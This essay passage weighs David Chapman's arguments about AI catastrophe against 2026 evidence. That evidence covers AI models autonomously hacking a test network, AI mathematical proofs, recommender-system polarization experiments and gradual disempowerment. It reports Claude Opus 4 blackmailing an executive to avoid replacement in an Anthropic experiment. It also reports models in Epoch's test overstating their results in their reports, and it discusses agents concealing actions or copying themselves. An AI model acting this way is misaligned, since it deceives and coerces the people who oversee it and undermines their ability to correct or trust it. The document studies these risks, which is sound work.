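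| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out several limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A good security team might well notice an attack within fifteen hours. The safeguards are less reassuring, because they help only while everyone who has such a model keeps them on.

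These results count against Chapman's suspicion that the link from intelligence to superpowers is mostly an assumption. The Astra models are general-purpose systems, and hacking was one of the powers Bostrom had listed twelve years earlier. But the results fit the rest of his argument well, because the models didn't need to be superintelligent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. So a model can be worse than a good employee at office work and still take over a well-built network for $168. At that price, who can use the model matters much more than whether it has goals of its own.

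Chapman's advice to secure computers before worrying about exotic scenarios also looks good, but it may be harder to follow than he suggests. The institute had secured this network, and both Astra models still broke into it in every completed run. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would reply, but somebody then has to fix those weaknesses. If organisations change as slowly as *AI as Normal Technology* says, that slowness protects people from hasty uses of AI but also leaves them exposed to attackers, who can act without waiting for approval.

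The speed of the change is also a problem for Chapman's view that predicting when "it" will happen wouldn't be useful, because an AI catastrophe is possible and people should simply try to avert it. That may be right about AGI. But once "it" is a specific power, as he recommends, the question has a clear meaning and the answer is useful, because a hospital with eight months to replace its old computers should do different things from one with twenty years.

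### Mathematics and AI research

AI's abilities in mathematics grew just as fast in 2026, but with much less effect on who has power. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, eighty years after he posed it. By July, somebody had used Anthropic's Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November.

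By most people's standards, proving the Riemann hypothesis would take more intelligence than breaking into a company, but a proof doesn't let its owner do much to anybody. Chapman's distinction between intelligence and power is useful here because ranking models by danger would put hacking above proofs, the reverse of ranking them by intelligence.

The proofs are stronger evidence against his suggestion that AI might be irrelevant to scientific progress. According to the notes to Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), anyone who wants to know what a superintelligent AI might do should investigate "what the most intelligent humans do, and how". That is still good advice, but mathematics now offers more direct evidence. AI has solved problems there that very intelligent people had failed to solve for decades, so it is plainly not irrelevant.

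Other kinds of research have been harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared their results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. After an adjustment for Sol's slower training, its method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older ideas. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then overstated the success and originality of their work in their reports.

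The choice of models may explain some of the contrast with mathematics, since OpenAI used internal models for several of its proofs and Epoch tested public ones. But a Fable model found the Jacobian counterexample, so that can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that mathematicians can check an answer quickly. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. A wrong proof fails however often someone resubmits it, whereas a useless training method will sometimes get a good score by luck. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on the website that continues Narayanan and Kapoor's project, similarly finds that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, and warns that much AI research isn't like that.

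Epoch's result may not hold for long. GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of the two models, never broke into Zero Energy, but its successor did every time. Epoch couldn't repeat the test fairly on newer models because their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without attribution, and still fell short of the original. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities of this kind are also getting harder to measure.

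Medicine, Chapman's main example of the progress people want, is less like mathematics than AI research is. A drug trial can take years whether a person or an AI thought of the drug, so an AI that produced a thousand promising drugs would mostly add to the number waiting for trials. His suggestion that institutions hold science back more than a shortage of intelligence does could still be right about medicine. It is a weaker reason for calm about AI research, which Bostrom's first superpower requires, because an experiment there needs only computers and may take hours.

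## How AI without a mind could cause a catastrophe

Chapman thinks the danger from AI is much the same whether or not machines can have goals, and he doesn't try to prove that they can. Many people dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe because they think machines can't really want anything. Most of the familiar stories are open to this objection because they involve an AI that pursues its own goals against human ones.

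### Self-awareness and agency

According to Arnold's summary, Chapman suggests on the page "Mind-like AI" that mental characteristics be treated as "in the eye of the beholder", and therefore as mainly irrelevant to risk. For this, Chapman needs only the claim that people can foresee what a machine will do without settling whether it is aware. Many philosophers would reject the stronger reading, that there is no fact about whether a machine is aware. A toothache, for example, doesn't seem to depend on anybody watching the person who has it.

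Even the weaker claim needs a qualification, because describing an AI in mental terms could help people predict its behavior, whether or not it feels anything. Someone facing a growling dog doesn't need a theory of dog consciousness, but it helps to know whether the dog is frightened or hungry, because the two behave differently. Similarly, if a model behaves as though it doesn't want to be replaced, describing it that way helps people anticipate what it will do next.

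Chapman treats agency similarly. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world, and upon or with other agents. Chapman considers the concept nebulous, and his page on it links to a video in which white blood cells look as if they have agency. A cell seems to hunt a bacterium, turning when it turns. The cell has no brain and is following a trail of chemicals, but it eats the bacterium whether or not that counts as agency.

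Chapman then takes the usual disaster story and removes the "real" agency from it. For example, an AI might shut down a country's power stations because it wants to rule. A program with no wants could take exactly the same steps because of how its makers trained it, and the power would still go out. This is a good answer to people who think that a machine without real goals must be harmless. However, it removes only the inner wanting and leaves the persistent behaviour in place. A program that looks for another way in when someone blocks it is more dangerous than one that stops, whatever we call the difference.

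Chapman's next page covers systems that don't behave like a person with a plan. The notes to Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023) say that people who worry only about human-like agency may overlook AIs "causing agent-like harms in inhuman ways". Similarly, a flu virus has no plan to evade vaccines, but it mutates and the versions that evade them spread, which looks rather like a strategy.

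In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reach a compatible view from anthropology and sociology. They dispute the common assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for agency inside a recommender system alone. The software acts together with the company that runs it and the people who post and click, and Chapman's main example depends on all three.

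### The Mooglebook scenario

The example concerns the recommender systems of "Mooglebook", Chapman's composite of the big technology companies. It goes roughly like this.

1. The companies train a system to maximise engagement, such as clicks, shares and viewing time, because engagement sells advertising.
2. The system shows different posts to billions of people, records how they respond, and shows more of whatever worked. Posts that make people angry with some other group often work.
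3. People who want an audience notice what spreads and produce more of it. Others share it, join campaigns and attack opponents. The system has no body and gives no orders, but people now do things in the world that feed it.
4. New ideologies form out of the material that spreads best. Universities, newspapers and governments use up their energy fighting over them, and people lose trust in these institutions and in each other.
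5. A crisis comes that the weakened society can't handle. The government collapses, or leaders under pressure from furious supporters start a war that nobody planned.

When Chapman wrote in early 2023, companies had been training systems for engagement for years, using users' responses. This learning resembles fuzzing, a computer security technique Chapman also discusses, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it fail. Testers can find the program's weak points this way without understanding how it works.

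In *Apocalypse now*, Chapman (2023) connects this with "recommender alignment", the problem of giving such a system an objective that serves its users. The audiobook's notes recommend an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a starting point. Russell has argued that a system trained for clicks can succeed either by learning what a person likes or by gradually changing the person so that their clicks are easier to predict. Training a system only on the next click doesn't reward it for changing people, but it may still change them by accident if the posts that get clicks today also make people more extreme.

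By then there was also some evidence that people adapt what they produce to the software. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to give more weight to comments and shares. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) described internal company documents about the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. European political parties had complained to Facebook that the new formula pushed them into negative campaigning. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. The party apparently disliked this shift, which Facebook hadn't asked for.

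The weakening of institutions is much harder to attribute to AI. Chapman (2023), in *Who is in control of AI?*, considers the degradation of critical institutions to the point of collapse "not just likely, but well under way". Institutions had lost trust by then. But in the United States, the share of people who trusted the federal government most of the time fell from about three quarters in the mid-1960s to about a quarter by 1980, long before news feeds existed. Recommender systems could have made a bad trend worse, or slowed a recovery, but Chapman is guessing about how much they contributed.

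The final collapse or war was conjecture in 2023 and still is. The nearest real case is probably Myanmar, where Facebook was the main source of news for many people online. Hateful posts about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread widely before the army drove more than 700,000 of them out of the country in 2017. United Nations investigators later criticised Facebook's role. But army officers secretly ran some of the accounts that spread the hatred, and soldiers did the killing, so some people intended the harm. The case suggests that a recommender system can help people commit an atrocity, but leaves open whether one could start a war by itself.

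Chapman's scenario also extends to text generators. A recommender system could only choose among posts that people had written, but a generator trained for engagement could write its own. The audiobook mentions Scott Alexander's short story "Sort By Controversial", in which a program learns to write statements so divisive that they tear apart the company that built it. Chapman doesn't present the story as evidence.

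Chapman can point to earlier mindless technologies that had large effects. Farrell and colleagues, who compare large AI models with writing and print, think we can learn more about AI's perils from such precedents than from worrying about superintelligent agents. Printed pamphlets helped to split Europe's churches, and long religious wars followed. Printing also spread science, and people eventually learned to live with it. A commenter under chavenet's MetaFilter post complained that Chapman has an "overly-online view of human behavior" and underestimates how well people adapt.

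### Two experiments on X

Researchers can test one link in the chain directly, by changing what people see and measuring how they feel about the other side.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. As each feed loaded, a language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, while control groups kept their usual order.

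Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers compare a two-point shift to about three years of the usual change in American attitudes. They detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

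A larger experiment gives Chapman less support. In 2023, Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched to the algorithm spent more time on the site and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues, including the war in Ukraine. They also began following conservative activists, and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. But the algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

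These results can be reconciled because Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile posts people saw, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that may both have contained many of them. So hostile posts do make people somewhat more hostile, but X's algorithm may not have been the main reason people saw them.

Chapman could object that neither experiment can detect the effect he cares about most. If an algorithm makes a political party nastier, the party becomes nastier for everyone, including the people in the control group. This objection to the method is fair, but it leaves his larger claim without much evidence either way. A two-point change on a questionnaire is also very far from a civil war, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow over years, fade as people got used to the posts, or change what anyone does offline.

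The first experiment also suggests a gentler remedy than shutting recommender systems down, as Chapman wants to do. An AI system made a feed less inflammatory just by reordering the posts. The difficulty is presumably commercial, since a company that did this for everybody might lose some of the engagement it sells.

### What LessWrong readers objected to

Readers on LessWrong discussed the book soon after it appeared, and several liked it. One was not fully convinced by the Mooglebook scenario but took it much more seriously than before. The readers had three main objections.

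One reader thought that Chapman dismisses alignment theory too quickly as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility, and suspected he did so partly to win over people who distrust long chains of deduction. But Chapman does argue, in Arnold's summary of his page about motivation, that speculation about autonomous AI relies on simplistic theories of motivation and confuses them with theories of ethics, and that systems built on such ideas would be monsters. This is a reasonable worry about a plan like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. It has little bearing on more modest work, such as checking whether a model deceives its users.

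The dismissal is also awkward for Chapman because Mooglebook is an alignment problem. The system does what its makers trained it to do, and hardly anybody wants the result. His best reply is that people can deal with this problem without a theory, by cutting off the system's supply of personal data or switching it off. The same reader thought this practical side was the book's strength, and liked the idea of treating AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, like a carcinogen in a product.

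Another reader accepted the general premise but doubted that middling disasters are more likely than very good or very bad outcomes. Chapman's page "A One-Bit Future" addresses this. In Arnold's summary, messy futures are "probably more likely, and in any case are more feasible to influence". Chapman could make a stronger case that they are more likely. There have been many wars and collapses but no human extinctions, and the Mooglebook scenario requires only technology that existed in 2023, while a sudden takeover would have required several new inventions.

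I don't think this settles the question, because history is a poor guide to a technology that has never existed, and AI has since gained some of the missing abilities. A third reader added that predictions of catastrophe have a bad record, which counts against Chapman's moderate apocalypses as well as extinction.

The same reader flatly rejected Chapman's claim that people have found dozens of plausible bad scenarios for AI and "zero that lead to good outcomes". The reader didn't describe a good scenario in any detail, but offered the natural abstraction hypothesis as a reason for hope. This is the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts, so an AI might already have a usable concept of what people value. Chapman could answer that a hopeful hypothesis isn't a scenario, but Narayanan and Kapoor do provide a fairly detailed and fairly pleasant one, in which AI spreads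 slowly, as electricity did.

His test is also lopsided, because a disaster is easier to tell as a story than a benefit, which often consists of many small improvements that nobody predicted. Someone who asked in 1990 for a specific path to a good outcome from the web would not have gotten a convincing answer. Still, Chapman concludes from the lack of beneficial scenarios that people should shut AI down unless they find a good path they can trust.

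### Losing control without a takeover

Alignment researchers have since described a scenario that also involves no hostile machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies look after people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does more and more of the work, this need weakens. People may keep the right to vote and to choose what they buy, but their votes and purchases would have less and less influence.

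Kulveit and colleagues compare AI's effect on governments to that of oil. A government funded by oil rather than taxes can ignore its citizens, and many do. AI could put most governments in that position. The effects would also reinforce each other, since companies with economic power can buy political influence, and culture, increasingly made by AI, affects how people vote and spend. The researchers argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over its own future even if no AI ever plotted against anyone.

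Gradual disempowerment is close in spirit to Chapman's scenario, but people have opposite roles in the two. Mooglebook depends on people's clicks and quarrels, while gradual disempowerment happens because AI makes people unnecessary. The riots and failing governments caused by Mooglebook would also be hard to miss, whereas gradual disempowerment might look like success for a long time, with growing economies and better services. Gradual disempowerment also requires AI that can replace people in most work, which the recommender systems of 2023 couldn't do.

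Chapman associates extreme outcomes with sudden superintelligence and moderate ones with ordinary systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme outcome that doesn't fit this division. It results from ordinary decisions, each of which may be sensible, and shutting down one kind of system wouldn't prevent it. Replacing a firm's accountants with AI, for example, isn't obviously dangerous, and a firm that refuses to do it may go out of business.

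### Agents that do behave like agents

Chapman wrote about systems that chose posts or completed text. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had by then broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network without human help. *Agency in Humans and AI* says that agency gives AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack, but also creates distinctive kinds of risk.

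In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company. A model would read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in a real office.

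The problem is the same whether or not Claude truly wanted to survive, because the executive would receive the same email either way. Chapman's argument about "real" agency therefore holds up well, but his leading example, the recommender system, holds up less well. A recommender system doesn't hide anything from the engineers who might switch it off, and the main obstacle to switching it off is the money it earns. An agent might conceal what it is doing, or copy itself elsewhere, if its training happened to produce that behaviour. People who run agents therefore have to test for concealment, which requires the kind of alignment research Chapman has little patience for.

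Agents could also make the Mooglebook scenario easier to bring about. In Chapman's version, people have to write the angry posts and run the campaigns, and they get tired, change their minds or take time off. The campaigns would need far fewer people if software could run thousands of accounts by itself.
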